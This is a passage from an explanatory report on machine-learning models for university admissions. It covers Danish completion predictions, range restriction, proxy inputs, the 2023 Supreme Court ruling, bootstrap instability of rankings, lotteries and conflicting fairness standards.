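The researchers addressed the question more directly when they divided the model's ranking into ten equal pools of about 265 applicants. In each pool, they compared the average predicted chance of admission with the share of applicants the university had admitted. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.998. The correlation alone would not prove good calibration, since probabilities that were all twice as high as they should be would give the same figure. The researchers plotted the admission rate for each pool but didn't print the numbers. The paper's figures of 50% predicted admissions in the highest pool and 20% in the next come from a hypothetical example of what a college might tell its staff.

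Most rejected applicants had predicted probabilities near the low end, while admitted applicants were spread across the whole range. The model was much better at identifying people the university would reject than at telling which of the others it would admit, and identifying rejections is less useful when places are scarce. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims suspect that the missing letters, essays and transcripts account for much of this. They advise showing staff only an applicant's pool, because a pool with a 90% admission rate might contain nine applicants certain to be admitted for every one with no chance, in which case nobody in it would have a 90% chance.

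Their model predicted past admission decisions, so the 91.9% measures agreement with the university and doesn't measure how the students did. The test files also came from the same year as the training files. A real admissions office would face a harder test, because accuracy falls when the applicant pool changes, as Dong and colleagues showed for New York high schools.

### Predicting completion in Denmark

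*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by predicting degree completion and testing on a later intake. The researchers used Danish national registers to train models on 376,802 students from 2006 to 2016 and test them on 47,404 students from 2017, of whom 68% completed the programme they had entered.

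Danes apply through a central system to a specific programme at a specific institution. Every programme ranks its applicants by their average school grade. It can also fill some places from a second ranking, which applicants have to opt into and which staff base on factors such as work experience, admission tests and written applications. In 2017, 19% of the students in the study got in by this second route. Their average school grade was 5.8, compared with 7.6 for students admitted on grades, but 74% of them completed their programmes, compared with 67% of those admitted on grades. A ranking by grades alone would not have reflected whatever made them more likely to finish.

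The main versions of the models used detailed school grades and the programme a student entered, but not sex, origin or family background. The researchers tried logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network that process a student's record as a sequence of events. One was an LSTM, an older design that processes the events one at a time, and the other was a transformer, the design behind current language models.

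The table shows the AUC of each method and the completion rate among the students it ranked in the lowest tenth of their programme. A low rate is better because a university would turn these students away if it had to cut places.

| Ranking method | AUC | Lowest tenth, admitted on grades | Lowest tenth, admitted by staff assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average with programme | up to 64.6% | – | – |
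| Ranking in use at the time | – | 55.4% | 64.5% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 68.5% | 45.2% | 57.7% |
| LSTM | 67.4% | 44.9% | 54.8% |
| Transformer | 69.6% | 42.2% | 54.8% |

Most of the gain in AUC came from using detailed grades. Logistic regression improved by 4.1 percentage points when it used these instead of only the grade average and programme. Replacing it with a transformer, which has about 26 million adjustable numbers, added 1.1 points. Extra data didn't help much either. The highest AUC was 70.5%, from a transformer that also used the list of programmes each student had applied to. Applicants could manipulate that information, and the Danish system excludes it by design.

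The completion rates come from a simulation based on a recent decision to cut student intake at Danish universities by 10%. For each programme, the researchers compared the students whom the existing rankings would have excluded with those whom each model would have excluded. Each method would have excluded 4,025 students in total. Those excluded by the existing rankings included 2,281 who went on to graduate, compared with 1,904 for logistic regression and 1,768 for the transformer. The LSTM had the lowest AUC of the four models, but it would have excluded fewer future graduates (1,863) than logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, so choosing among these three by AUC would have given a worse result at this cut-off.

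These models are still imprecise. Of the students whom the transformer ranked lowest, 44% completed their degrees, so if the government had used it to select students, it would have refused nearly as many future graduates as non-graduates.

Nielsen and colleagues found that the models clearly outperformed school grades and staff assessment only in the lowest 10 to 20% of each programme. They plot completion rates for all ten deciles but give exact figures only for the lowest. Completion would also be a poor test of who belongs in the top decile, because 68% of students finished, so a perfect ranking would show 100% completion in each of the six highest deciles. The study supports using a model to decide where a cut should fall or who might need help, but it is of little use to a scholarship provider looking for the best tenth of applicants.

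### Accuracy for different groups of Danish students

Nielsen and colleagues also checked whether the rankings worked equally well for men and women, for students with and without an immigrant background, and for students above and below the median on an index of their parents' income, wealth and education. For each comparison, they measured the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which is 0 if the method ranks both groups equally well. On this measure most of the models did about as well as the existing admissions rankings, and the LSTM did somewhat better. They also found no sign that a given predicted probability meant something different in different groups.

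But the models' error rates did differ between groups, and the errors generally went against historically disadvantaged groups, although between the sexes they went against men. This can happen even when a model ranks people equally well within each group, which is what a group's ROC curve shows, because a university applies its cut-off to everyone at once. If one group's scores are lower overall, more of its future graduates will fall below the cut-off.

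### Eighty-six million dollars and the cost of overrides

Nielsen and colleagues valued better selection using the lowest available estimate of what higher education adds to a Dane's income, 2.4 million kroner per person in 2007 prices. They assumed the state would collect 37.7% of this in income tax and 23% in consumption tax. Adjusted for inflation, the tax revenue came to about $230,000 per graduate. Logistic regression would have preserved 377 more graduates than the existing rankings, worth about $86 million from each year's intake. The transformer's 136 additional graduates would have been worth another $31 million.

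The estimate compares two ways of making the same cut in places, so it doesn't measure what Denmark would gain by adopting a model without reducing the number of places. It also assumes that students rejected by one programme don't change the outcome by enrolling in another. It applies the consumption tax to the whole 2.4 million kroner, including the part already paid in income tax, which probably makes the figure a little too high. Using the lowest estimate of the income gain has the opposite effect.

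Building the system would cost about $1 million, and running it another $1 million a year. By far the largest cost, $15.6 million a year, comes from letting people override the model. Nielsen and colleagues had no Danish data on how often this would happen, so they used a figure of 18% from research on judges overriding algorithmic recommendations in American bail cases. They assumed that 18% of the extra graduates would be lost, as though the overridden decisions had followed the existing rankings.

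They call this a very uncertain estimate. It could be much too low for a system that leaves staff free to decide. In a trial covering 19,545 applications, Lee, Alvero and colleagues randomly varied which of their two models' scores admissions officers saw. When the scores differed, showing the higher one made no detectable difference to an applicant's chance of admission. If Danish staff had the final say and paid as little attention to the score, most of the gain would disappear. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out cases in which a person is right to override the model. There would presumably be some, because staff see essays and CVs that the models never had.

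The 2017 test was also easier than real use would be. The training data included whether students who started in 2016 completed their degrees. A ministry ranking applicants in 2017 couldn't have known who would finish a three-year degree begun the year before, so it would have had to train the model on older records. Denmark's registers are also unusually complete, and a country without such registers should not expect the same accuracy.

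### Testing only the people who got in

Because of selective labels, the Danish researchers could evaluate rejecting some of the admitted students but not admitting people who had been refused. Selection also distorts measures of accuracy among admitted students, an effect statisticians call range restriction. When a university chooses people with high scores, the scores of those admitted are fairly similar, so differences between them predict less than differences across the whole applicant pool would.

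Testing a model only on admitted students can greatly lower its measured AUC. Suppose the university admits the 1,000 applicants ranked highest by the model in the illustration, which has an AUC of 0.87. Half of them are top performers. If analysts test the same model on only these 1,000 students, they will find an AUC of about 0.70. The AUC falls because most of the model's success came from ranking weak applicants low, and those applicants are no longer in the data.

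Correlations shrink in the same way. If r is the correlation between a score and later grades among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among admitted students is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

When scores follow a normal curve and a university admits the top tenth by score alone, u is about 0.41. A correlation of 0.50 among applicants then becomes 0.23 among students. *Machine Learning Based Student Grade Prediction* (2017) found that university grades had a correlation of 0.29 with entry-test scores and 0.28 with school results. Both figures come only from admitted students, so the test and the school results could have been considerably better at predicting grades across the whole applicant pool. Analysts who know the spread among all applicants can estimate how much better by running the formula backwards.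 This estimate is less reliable after holistic review, because universities then admit people for many reasons besides their scores.

Such reasons can also bias the results, as the exceptional letters did in the example of selective labels. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, point out that the bias can go in either direction. The test will look less informative than it is if whatever got low scorers admitted also helps them get good grades at university, and more informative than it is if it goes with poorer grades.

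Range restriction may also help explain why studies disagree about which inputs predict best. Friedman and colleagues examined 14,620 students at several "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Test scores explained 19% of the variation in first-year grades, and school grades explained 5%. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse at a large urban system that admits a much broader range of students. There, a one-standard-deviation rise in school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as a similar rise in SAT scores.

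At the most selective colleges, many applicants have school grades at or near the maximum of 4.0, so there is little variation in grades to use for prediction. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation has made this worse. Bunching near the top can't fully explain why grades predict poorly, because test scores at these colleges are also bunched and still predict fairly well. The outcome being predicted also differs. School grades partly reflect regular attendance, which may matter more for finishing a degree than for getting an A in the first year. Whatever the causes, a university can't assume that a model will be as accurate for its own applicants as it was somewhere with a different intake.

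Range restriction also complicates the Danish comparison. Most of the students in the test had been selected on their average school grade, so that average varied less within a given programme than it did among applicants. The models used individual course grades, which selection had restricted less directly, and part of their advantage over the grade average may come from this. That doesn't matter for deciding which admitted students to cut, the question Nielsen and colleagues set out to answer, but the advantage could be smaller in a full pool of applicants. The difference between the Danish AUC of about 0.70 and the American 0.87 also doesn't show that the American models are better, because the American figure covers all applicants, the Danish one covers only those who got in, and the models predict different things.

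### Few direct tests of picking the best

A selective university most wants to know how many of its best students a model would have ranked in the top tenth of applicants. Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure this directly. Most of the recent studies predict average performance or try to find students who are likely to struggle.

In Colombia, for example, *Actionable Learning Analytics* uses school-leaving test scores and family background to predict results in SABER PRO, an examination for university students, in order to direct support to those at risk of doing badly. A model that identifies these students well may not be good at picking the strongest applicants, as the two imaginary models with an AUC of 0.70 show.

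Other studies use information that an admissions office wouldn't have. *Comparison of machine learning classification and regression models* reports an AUC of 0.87 for predicting the academic performance of 922 postgraduates in public health at Alexandria University in Egypt. The most important input was the number of courses a student had failed, which largely reflects the performance the model is supposed to predict. *Description And Prediction*, a thesis from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, has a more suitable target, graduation with distinction, but its models use up to two years of university grades. They could therefore help in advising current students but not in selecting new ones.

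Some datasets are too small to show much about accuracy in the top tenth. *Machine Learning Methods to Predict the Academic Performance of Pre‐Clinical Dental Students* (Koseoglu, Ampadi Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) uses only information from before university, such as school grades, entrance exam scores and parents' income, but it covers just 96 dental graduates in Türkiye. The top tenth of that group is about ten people, so misplacing one of them changes recall by about ten percentage points.

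Ranking applicants by test score alone might miss some strong students. Hsu and Schombert (2010), in *Data Mining the University*, analysed the records of University of Oregon undergraduates from 2000 to 2004 and found correlations of roughly 0.35 to 0.50 between SAT scores and later grades in a student's main subject. In most subjects, some students with excellent grades, even a perfect 4.0, had SAT scores below 1000, which was about the average for all test-takers. A selective university that ranked applicants by SAT score would have rejected them. In a few subjects, however, hardly anyone with a score below a certain level did well. Combining test scores and school grades with roughly equal weight predicted later grades better than either alone.

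A university could run a more direct test on its own records. It would train a model on older intakes and then, without changing the model, rank a later intake using only the application files. Once first-year grades were available, it could count how many students in the top decile by grades had also been in the top decile by model score, and do the same for a ranking by school grades alone. With 1,000 enrolled students, each top decile contains 100 people. If 26 of the top 100 by first-year grades were also in the model's top 100, the margin of error would run from about 17 to 35, so it would take several years of intakes to tell a mediocre model from a fairly good one. Because of selective labels, the test would also leave out any applicants the university had turned away who would have been top performers.

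## Choosing the inputs and checking whether the ranking is stable

Before running a test like this, a university has to decide which parts of the application the model should use. Applicants to American colleges usually supply their school grades, courses, test scores, activities, essays and intended major, along with details of their school and family. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, studied applications to one highly selective, engineering-focused university. After they excluded names, contact details and uploaded documents such as transcripts, each application still contained 302 inputs.

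The choice of inputs can change who ranks near the top. Chance can too, because two models trained on slightly different samples of the same past application files may rank an applicant quite differently.

### Inputs that carry other information

An input that predicts the target well can still cause problems. It may be a proxy for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose use in decisions the law restricts. Applicants may also be able to change it without becoming better students.

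| Input | What else it may reflect | How an applicant could change it |
|---|---|---|
| School grades | How strictly the school marks | Taking easier courses |
| Test scores | Family income, race | Coaching, resitting, or withholding a low score |
| Courses taken | What the school offers | Choosing courses for how they look |
| Activities | Free time and money | Exaggerating |
| Intended major | Sex | Naming a less crowded subject |
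| School attended | Neighbourhood, income, race | Moving, which few families can do |
| Parents' income and education | Race, immigration history | Misreporting, if nobody checks |

It can be hard to separate achievement from opportunity in an applicant's course record. Lee and colleagues cite federal figures showing that 38% of public high schools with high Black and Hispanic enrolment offered calculus, compared with 50% of public high schools overall. A model that rewards calculus will therefore mark down some applicants for a decision their school made. But ignoring calculus would discard useful information about who is ready for an engineering degree. A university that knows what each school offers could instead compare the courses applicants took with those available to them.

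The researchers classed 29 of their inputs as uncontrollable, including race, sex, citizenship, family income, parents' education and type of school. These are hard to manipulate, but a model that relied on them would score people largely by their background. Applicants can choose their major, however, so they can pick one to improve their score. The effect of such choices is hard to measure in advance because past applicants didn't know how a model would score them. For example, if applicants had known that GRADE lowered scores for machine learning and robotics, some could have named another research area, making the input less informative.

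As Gándara and Anahideh warned, a model can pick up race from other inputs even after a university deletes it. A university can check for this by training a second model to predict race from the remaining inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the admissions model could be using race indirectly. The check requires data on race, so the university has to keep that data for audits even if the model and application readers don't see it.

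People whose scores are treated identically can still have unequal chances. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (2018) shows this with a theoretical model in which a college applies one exam cut-off to everybody. If ability is distributed differently in two groups, it will also be distributed differently among the students admitted from each. Employers then have a reason to treat equally able graduates differently according to their group.

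### When test scores become optional

Many American colleges stopped requiring test scores during the Covid-19 pandemic. Among colleges on the Common Application, the share that required them fell from 55% in 2019 to 4% in 2023, and the share of applicants who submitted them fell from 76% to 45%, according to figures that Lee and colleagues quote. A missing score is hard to interpret, because the applicant may have done badly or may never have taken the test. Lee and colleagues filled in the missing values and added an input recording which scores were missing, so that a model could learn whether the college tended to reject people who didn't submit one.

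*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) describes a trade-off in which a college that drops tests learns less about each applicant but can consider people for whom the test was a barrier. The balance between these effects should depend on how much the rest of the application reveals and how many people the requirement kept out, so different colleges could reasonably decide differently.

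*Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions* (Van Busum and Fang, 2024) compared models from before and after a large urban research university in Indiana made test scores optional. The models predicted which applicants the university admitted directly to its School of Science. The data covered about 11,600 applicants from the years when scores were required and about 7,900 from roughly the first two years when they weren't. The study found that the make-up of the admitted students changed significantly under the test-optional policy.

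The comparison is less informative about the models themselves. Under the old policy, the university applied cut-offs to grades and test scores, so a model trained on those decisions mainly had to learn the cut-offs. High accuracy would show only that it had done so, and grades and scores would unsurprisingly be important inputs. For the test-optional years, Van Busum and Fang left out test scores, although applicants could still submit them, so the models may have lacked information that affected some decisions.

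The applicant pool may also have changed between the two periods, in which case the policy would not explain all of the change in who was admitted. The paper's text is inconsistent with one of its tables on how accurate the models were for different racial groups, so the paper is not a reliable source on that question.

### What the Supreme Court ruled out

American public universities, and private ones that take federal money, can no longer use race as an input. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that race-conscious admissions violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. These universities may not give an applicant credit for belonging to a particular racial group, whether a human reader or a model evaluates the application.

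A college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, provided it credits the applicant for a personal quality, such as courage, and doesn't use essays to restore the practice the Court banned. The ruling doesn't forbid preferences for applicants from poor families or whose parents did not go to college. The Court left open whether military academies may consider race.

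The law is less clear on models trained on earlier decisions. Lee and colleagues point out that if a college used to practise affirmative action, training a model to copy its decisions could arguably break the law even without race as an input, because the model would carry the old preference forward. It could do this by giving extra weight to inputs correlated with race.

People can do the same thing without a model. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) considers colleges that are barred from using race but are under pressure to admit more minority students. In theory, such a college will favour applicants within each racial group who resemble minority applicants in other ways. In 2006, the University of California, Los Angeles faced both a state ban on affirmative action and protests over low Black enrolment. It redesigned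 its admissions process, and its decisions within racial groups shifted as the theory predicted. A white applicant's chances could therefore change because of a policy meant to increase the number of Black students.

Class-based preferences are a weak substitute for race-based ones. *How Workable Are Class-Based and Race-Neutral Alternatives at Leading American Universities?*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes simulations by Reardon and colleagues of the most selective tenth of institutions. When the simulated colleges gave strong preferences for class and none for race, Black and Latino students made up 10.2% of the student body, less than half their share under a strong race-conscious programme.

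### Removing inputs from 59,833 applications

Lee and colleagues tested what happens to a ranking when a college removes race from its model. Like the model that Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims had built, theirs used gradient-boosted decision trees to predict admission. They used all 59,833 regular-round applications that their university received from 2019–20 to 2022–23. They trained the model on the first three years and tested it on the 15,540 applications from the last, when the university admitted 5.0% of applicants and put 16.1% on its waiting list.

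The researchers ranked the 15,540 applicants by their predicted chance of admission. The top pool was the two highest deciles, about 3,100 people. Admissions staff read every application twice, so a low rank did not mean automatic rejection. However, there were more good applicants than places. After talking to the admissions office, the researchers assumed that staff might fill the class before they reached the later files, but could not measure how often this happened.

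They then retrained the model without certain inputs. One version left out the 12 inputs describing race and ethnicity, another only the intended major, and another all 29 uncontrollable inputs. The table shows who was in the top pool for each version. "Minority" means underrepresented minority applicants, the Common Application's term for those who are Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander. Low-income applicants are those who received an application fee waiver.

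| Inputs used | Minority | Low-income | First in family to attend college | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| All except race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| All except intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Only controllable ones | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |
| (Whole applicant pool) | 16% | 32% | 20% | 21% |

The model put roughly two-thirds of all minority applicants in the top pool when it used every input, and about a quarter when race was removed. The remaining inputs evidently didn't make up for the loss, even though several of them are related to race. With every input included, minority applicants made up 53% of the top pool, close to their 51% share of admitted students, as expected from a model trained to copy decisions made when race could count.

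The results did not depend much on the size of the top pool, although the differences shrank as it grew. The one exception was that removing race slightly raised the share of first-generation applicants when the pool contained only the top decile. The researchers also retrained the models to predict being either admitted or waitlisted. The minority share then started lower, but it still fell when they removed race.

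The main figures are the same in the preprint of June 2024 and the version published that October, but two details changed. Lee and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the admissions office had explored using machine-generated scores to order its files, and in the published version that it had implemented them. The preprint also described the difference between 47% and 49% as not statistically significant, while the published version gives a p-value of 0.003, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The result may have changed because the researchers switched to a less strict correction for making many comparisons. They still did not consider the difference, about 60 people in a top pool of 3,100, important in practice.

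### Whether the top pool lost or gained merit

The published title claims that ending affirmative action does not improve academic merit. That claim depends on what the last column of the table measures. Lee and colleagues counted applicants as having merit if the university had admitted or waitlisted them. They included waitlisted applicants because they had met the standard and missed out for lack of space. Only 21% of the combined group were minority applicants, which suggested to the researchers that race had less influence on who was in this group than on who was admitted.

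This is a reasonable way to check whether a model still finds people the university considered qualified, but not whether it finds the best of them. About three applicants were waitlisted for every one admitted, so a top pool could lose many of the people the university most wanted and replace them with waitlisted applicants. Removing race probably reduced the share of the pool that the university had admitted, since race had helped to predict admission. Whether that would be a loss of merit depends on whether the university was right to consider race, which is disputed.

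The researchers' other measure, test scores, doesn't depend on the university's decisions. Without race data, the average percentile in the top pool rose from 97.0 to 97.8, about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. This increase is very small, though supporters of the ruling can fairly point to it. The averages also leave out applicants who submitted no score, about a third of the test year's pool.

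Neither measure covers how students performed at university. The New York Post's *Why the End of Affirmative Action Is Good for Black Science Students* (2023), an opinion piece published the week after the ruling, suggested that more people from racial minorities might reach top-quality jobs as a result. Testing that would take data on grades, degrees and careers. Without such data, the study can't rule out that students from the new top pool would do somewhat better or worse than those from the old one.

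The effect on enrolment also depends on how applicants and colleges respond. Applicants may write more about their backgrounds, and colleges may pay more attention to family income. Lee and colleagues describe early results after the ruling as mixed. Many selective colleges reported a fall in minority enrolment, in some cases a very large one, but others reported none.

### Retraining the model 1,000 times

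The same study tested how far an applicant's place in the top pool depends on chance. The researchers used bootstrapping, which meant drawing a random sample from the 44,293 training applications and returning each one after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They trained a model on the sample, ranked the 15,540 test applicants and recorded who was in the top fifth. They repeated this until they had 1,000 models, ranking the same test applicants each time.

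To summarise the results, they used self-consistency, a measure that Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, had developed. In this setting, it is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about whether an applicant belongs in the top pool. If M is the number of models, M1 the number that put her in the top pool and M0 the number that leave her out, then

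sc = 1 − 2·M0·M1 / (M(M − 1)).

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 models put an applicant in the top pool and 100 leave her out. Her self-consistency is

1 − (2 × 100 × 900) / (1,000 × 999) = 1 − 180,000 / 999,000 ≈ 0.82,

so two models would disagree about her 18% of the time. If all the models agree, the figure is 1, whether they include the applicant or exclude her. If they split evenly, it is about 0.5, the lowest possible value.

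Lee and colleagues called an outcome consistent if its self-consistency was at least 0.95, which requires at least 975 of the 1,000 models to agree. By this standard, 9% of applicants were consistently in the top pool, 60% were consistently outside it, and the other 31% had arbitrary outcomes. Each model's top pool holds 20% of applicants, so more than half the people in it might have missed out with a different training sample.

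"Arbitrary" is a strong word for some of these cases. It covers the applicant whom 900 models chose and would cover one whom 970 chose, though both are fairly safe. It also covers people whom only 30 models chose. The 31% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly a third of applicants had about an even chance of being chosen. But the researchers found that, at every threshold, people who usually made the top pool had less stable results than people who usually didn't.

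Without race data, only 5% of applicants were consistently in the top pool, 53% were consistently outside it, and 42% had arbitrary outcomes. About three-quarters of the top pool came from this last group. The average rate of disagreement between models rose by 39%. A likely reason is that race had strongly predicted the university's decisions, and without it more applicants had similar scores near the cut-off, where a small change can move someone across.

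In their preprint, Lee and colleagues found that outcomes became more arbitrary for white, Asian, Hispanic and multiracial applicants and slightly less arbitrary for Black applicants. The Black applicants' results were more stable because the models left more of them out of the top pool every time.

A ranking can be stable, as the program at St George's was, without being accurate. The researchers also ranked applicants by the most advanced maths course they had taken and then by test score. Resampling the old files can't change that ranking, because it involves no training. But the university had admitted or waitlisted only 37% of the people ranked at the top.

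The resampling test also keeps the applicant pool fixed, so it doesn't measure the instability that Dong and colleagues found when the pool changes. New York City largely avoids both problems when it tells families whether a child's chance of getting into a high-school programme is low, medium or high. The city applies the schools' known rules to various assumed pools of applicants instead of training a model on past results. A college can't do this if its decisions depend on readers' judgement.

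### Averaging, lotteries and closer reading

The simplest response to instability is to train many models and average their scores or take a majority vote. The ranking then depends less on any one sample, and accuracy usually improves. But combining models doesn't help much when they are evenly split. If 510 of 1,000 models put one applicant in the top pool and 490 put another there, a majority vote would include only the first and would not show how close the two were.

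Cooper and colleagues found many such cases in COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records that researchers often use to study fairness. When they trained one common type of model to predict who would reoffend, nearly a quarter of the people had a self-consistency of about 0.5. To address this, the researchers made no prediction when self-consistency fell below a chosen level. In a test on income data with the level set at 0.75, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people set aside, compared with 8% of the rest. An admissions office could send these cases to a human reader.

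This suits a system where the model only sets the reading order, but it could take a lot of staff time. At the university in the admissions study, the 9% of applicants consistently in the top pool and the 31% with arbitrary outcomes add up to about 6,200 files, twice as many as the original top pool. A lower threshold would reduce the number. Averaging groups of models before checking whether they agree would also reduce it, though Cooper and colleagues found that averaging left more errors among the remaining predictions.

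The share of cases set aside can also differ between groups, and in the income data it was higher for men. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw large differences, and they regard setting aside more cases from one group as arguably better than making arbitrary predictions about that group. The difference could still be unfair in admissions if readers rated applicants lower than the model did. Readers also disagree with each other, as the scores at Texas showed, so sending a borderline file to one reader may replace one arbitrary decision with another. The reader can at least consult the transcript and letters, which were not among the model's inputs.

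A lottery may be better than a strict cutoff when the candidates just above and just below the line are much alike. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its case on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Broome argued that if two people with equal claims to something scarce should have equal chances of getting it, someone with a slightly weaker claim should have some chance too. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a weak claim won a lottery against someone with a far stronger one. In response, the paper proposes giving some places outright to the strongest candidates and holding a lottery for the rest.

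In one version, every applicant whom all the resampled models select gets a place. A weighted lottery fills the remaining places, with each applicant's weight equal to the share of models that selected them. An applicant selected by 900 of 1,000 models would have nine times the weight of one selected by 100, and an applicant selected by none would have no chance of a place.

Jain and colleagues tried this on Swiss records from 2003, selecting a quarter of unemployed people for help and measuring precision as the share of those selected who had remained out of work for at least a year. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the lottery covered 32% of the places and 15% of the people, and precision fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With single decision trees, which are less stable, the lottery covered 74% of the places and precision fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. Choosing at random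 reduced precision only slightly because the models couldn't reliably tell these people apart. Much the same should be true of applicants near a cut-off, but the researchers did not test admissions data.

Lotteries could also help if several colleges bought the same software. An applicant whom the model underrated might otherwise be refused everywhere, but a separate lottery at each college would give her several chances. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, lotteries that lowered expected precision by 2% reduced the share of people refused by every decision-maker by over 20%.

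But a lottery can't correct a bad target variable, because all 1,000 models may learn the same bias from it, which the lottery weights will then include. Some applicants would also resent losing a place by chance, although Ireland already breaks ties this way and some medical schools have admitted students by lottery.

It makes sense to combine several models when deciding which files to read first, and to give an early reading to the applicants they disagree about. When the number of scholarships is fixed, a lottery among candidates who still look equally good after a full reading is easier to defend than a ranking that might have been different if the model had been trained on another sample of past files.

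## Testing whether errors fall evenly across groups

A model can be accurate overall and rank applicants consistently, yet make its most damaging mistakes mainly about one group. To check for this, a university compares the model's results across groups, such as men and women or richer and poorer applicants. It first has to decide what should be equal across groups, and the main options conflict.

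### Three possible standards

Equal selection rates means that the model selects the same share of each group. For groups A and B,

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B),

where P(x | y) is the probability of x among people for whom y is true.

Equal error rates means that people who would have the same outcome face the same risk of a mistake, whatever their group. This requires two equations:

P(rejected | would succeed, A) = P(rejected | would succeed, B)

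P(selected | would not succeed, A) = P(selected | would not succeed, B)

The first compares false negative rates and the second compares false positive rates.

Equal meaning of a score is calibration within each group. Applicants with the same score s should succeed equally often:

P(succeeds | score s, A) = P(succeeds | score s, B).

When a model gives only a yes or a no, the closest equivalent for the people it selects is equal precision.

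### Why the standards conflict

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 would succeed, and in group B, 300 would. A model has precision and recall of 70% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 500 | 300 |
| Selected | 500 | 300 |
| Selected and would succeed | 350 | 210 |
| Selected, of those who would not succeed | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (12.9%) |
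| Would have succeeded, of those rejected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (12.9%) |

The model finds the same share of good applicants in each group, and its selections are equally reliable. But someone in group A who would not succeed is more than twice as likely to get a place as a similar person in group B. If p is a group's base rate, then

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p).

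With recall and precision fixed, the false positive rate depends only on p / (1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to 30% without changing its recall, the university would have to select another 120 people from group B who would not succeed. Precision in that group would drop to 50%.

Selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 30% for group B, and a perfect model wouldn't remove this gap. If the university gave each group 400 of its 800 places, it would turn away 100 people from group A who would succeed and admit 100 from group B who would not.

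Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score equals its base rate, so two groups with different base rates can't have the same average score. Calibration and equal error rates are compatible only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes that these criteria otherwise conflict.

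How severe the conflict is depends on the model's accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for scores that are calibrated across the whole pool:

gaps between people with the same outcome + gaps between people with the same score = E × (b₁ − b₀).

The gaps are differences between groups, weighted by how many people they affect and how far the groups overlap. E is the average squared error of the predictions, b₁ is group B's share of everyone who would succeed (37.5% in the example), and b₀ is its share of everyone who would not (58.3%). If each decision is treated as a score equal to the actual success rate of the applicants who received it (70% for those selected and 20% for those rejected), E is 0.18 and the total is −0.0375. One third of that total comes from the difference in false positive rates, and two thirds from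 the difference between the groups' rejected applicants, shown in the last row of the table.

A correction that leaves E unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of gap for another, while a more accurate model reduces the total. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the equation, so a total near zero could hide serious unfairness to both groups.

### What each standard protects

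Equal selection rates protect a group's access to places. This standard appeals most to people who distrust the records behind the model, since checking it requires no data on who succeeded. It often rests on the assumption, stated in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), that skills would be the same across groups without bias. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, warn that a model could reject low-income applicants more often because they tend to have lower test scores and university grades. American employment regulators use a looser version, the 80% rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. The usual objection is that equal selection rates can require a university to pass over people who would do better, as the perfect model showed.

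When error rates are equal across groups, people who would succeed don't face worse odds because of their group. Elzayn and Goldin trace this standard partly to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) and describe its basis as horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated the same. But because of selective labels, a university can't fully check its error rates. The standard also treats students as having rightly failed even when they failed because discrimination at university lowered their results.

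When a score means the same thing in every group, applicants with equal scores are held to the same standard. If a score of 60% meant a 70% chance of success in one group and 50% in another, staff would also have a reason to treat equal scores differently. Elzayn and Goldin cite the philosopher Brian Hedden, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues, among those who treat this consistent meaning as an important part of fairness. But it doesn't guarantee that mistakes fall evenly. The Danish models' error rates differed between groups, even though their probabilities meant much the same in each.

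A good model will usually produce unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups, so unequal error rates don't prove that a model is badly built. If the same score corresponds to different average outcomes in different groups, that is a clearer sign that something is wrong with the scores. A university should still report both measures for each group, because the errors affect applicants whatever the cause.

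### Predicting degrees for students from 2002

Gándara and Anahideh's warning about past completion rates is based on the best-known American study of racial differences in such errors, *Inside the Black Box* (2023), which they wrote with colleagues. They used the Education Longitudinal Study, a national survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. From a dataset of 15,244 students, they kept those who had attended a four-year college and predicted whether each would earn at least a bachelor's degree within eight years of the expected end of high school.

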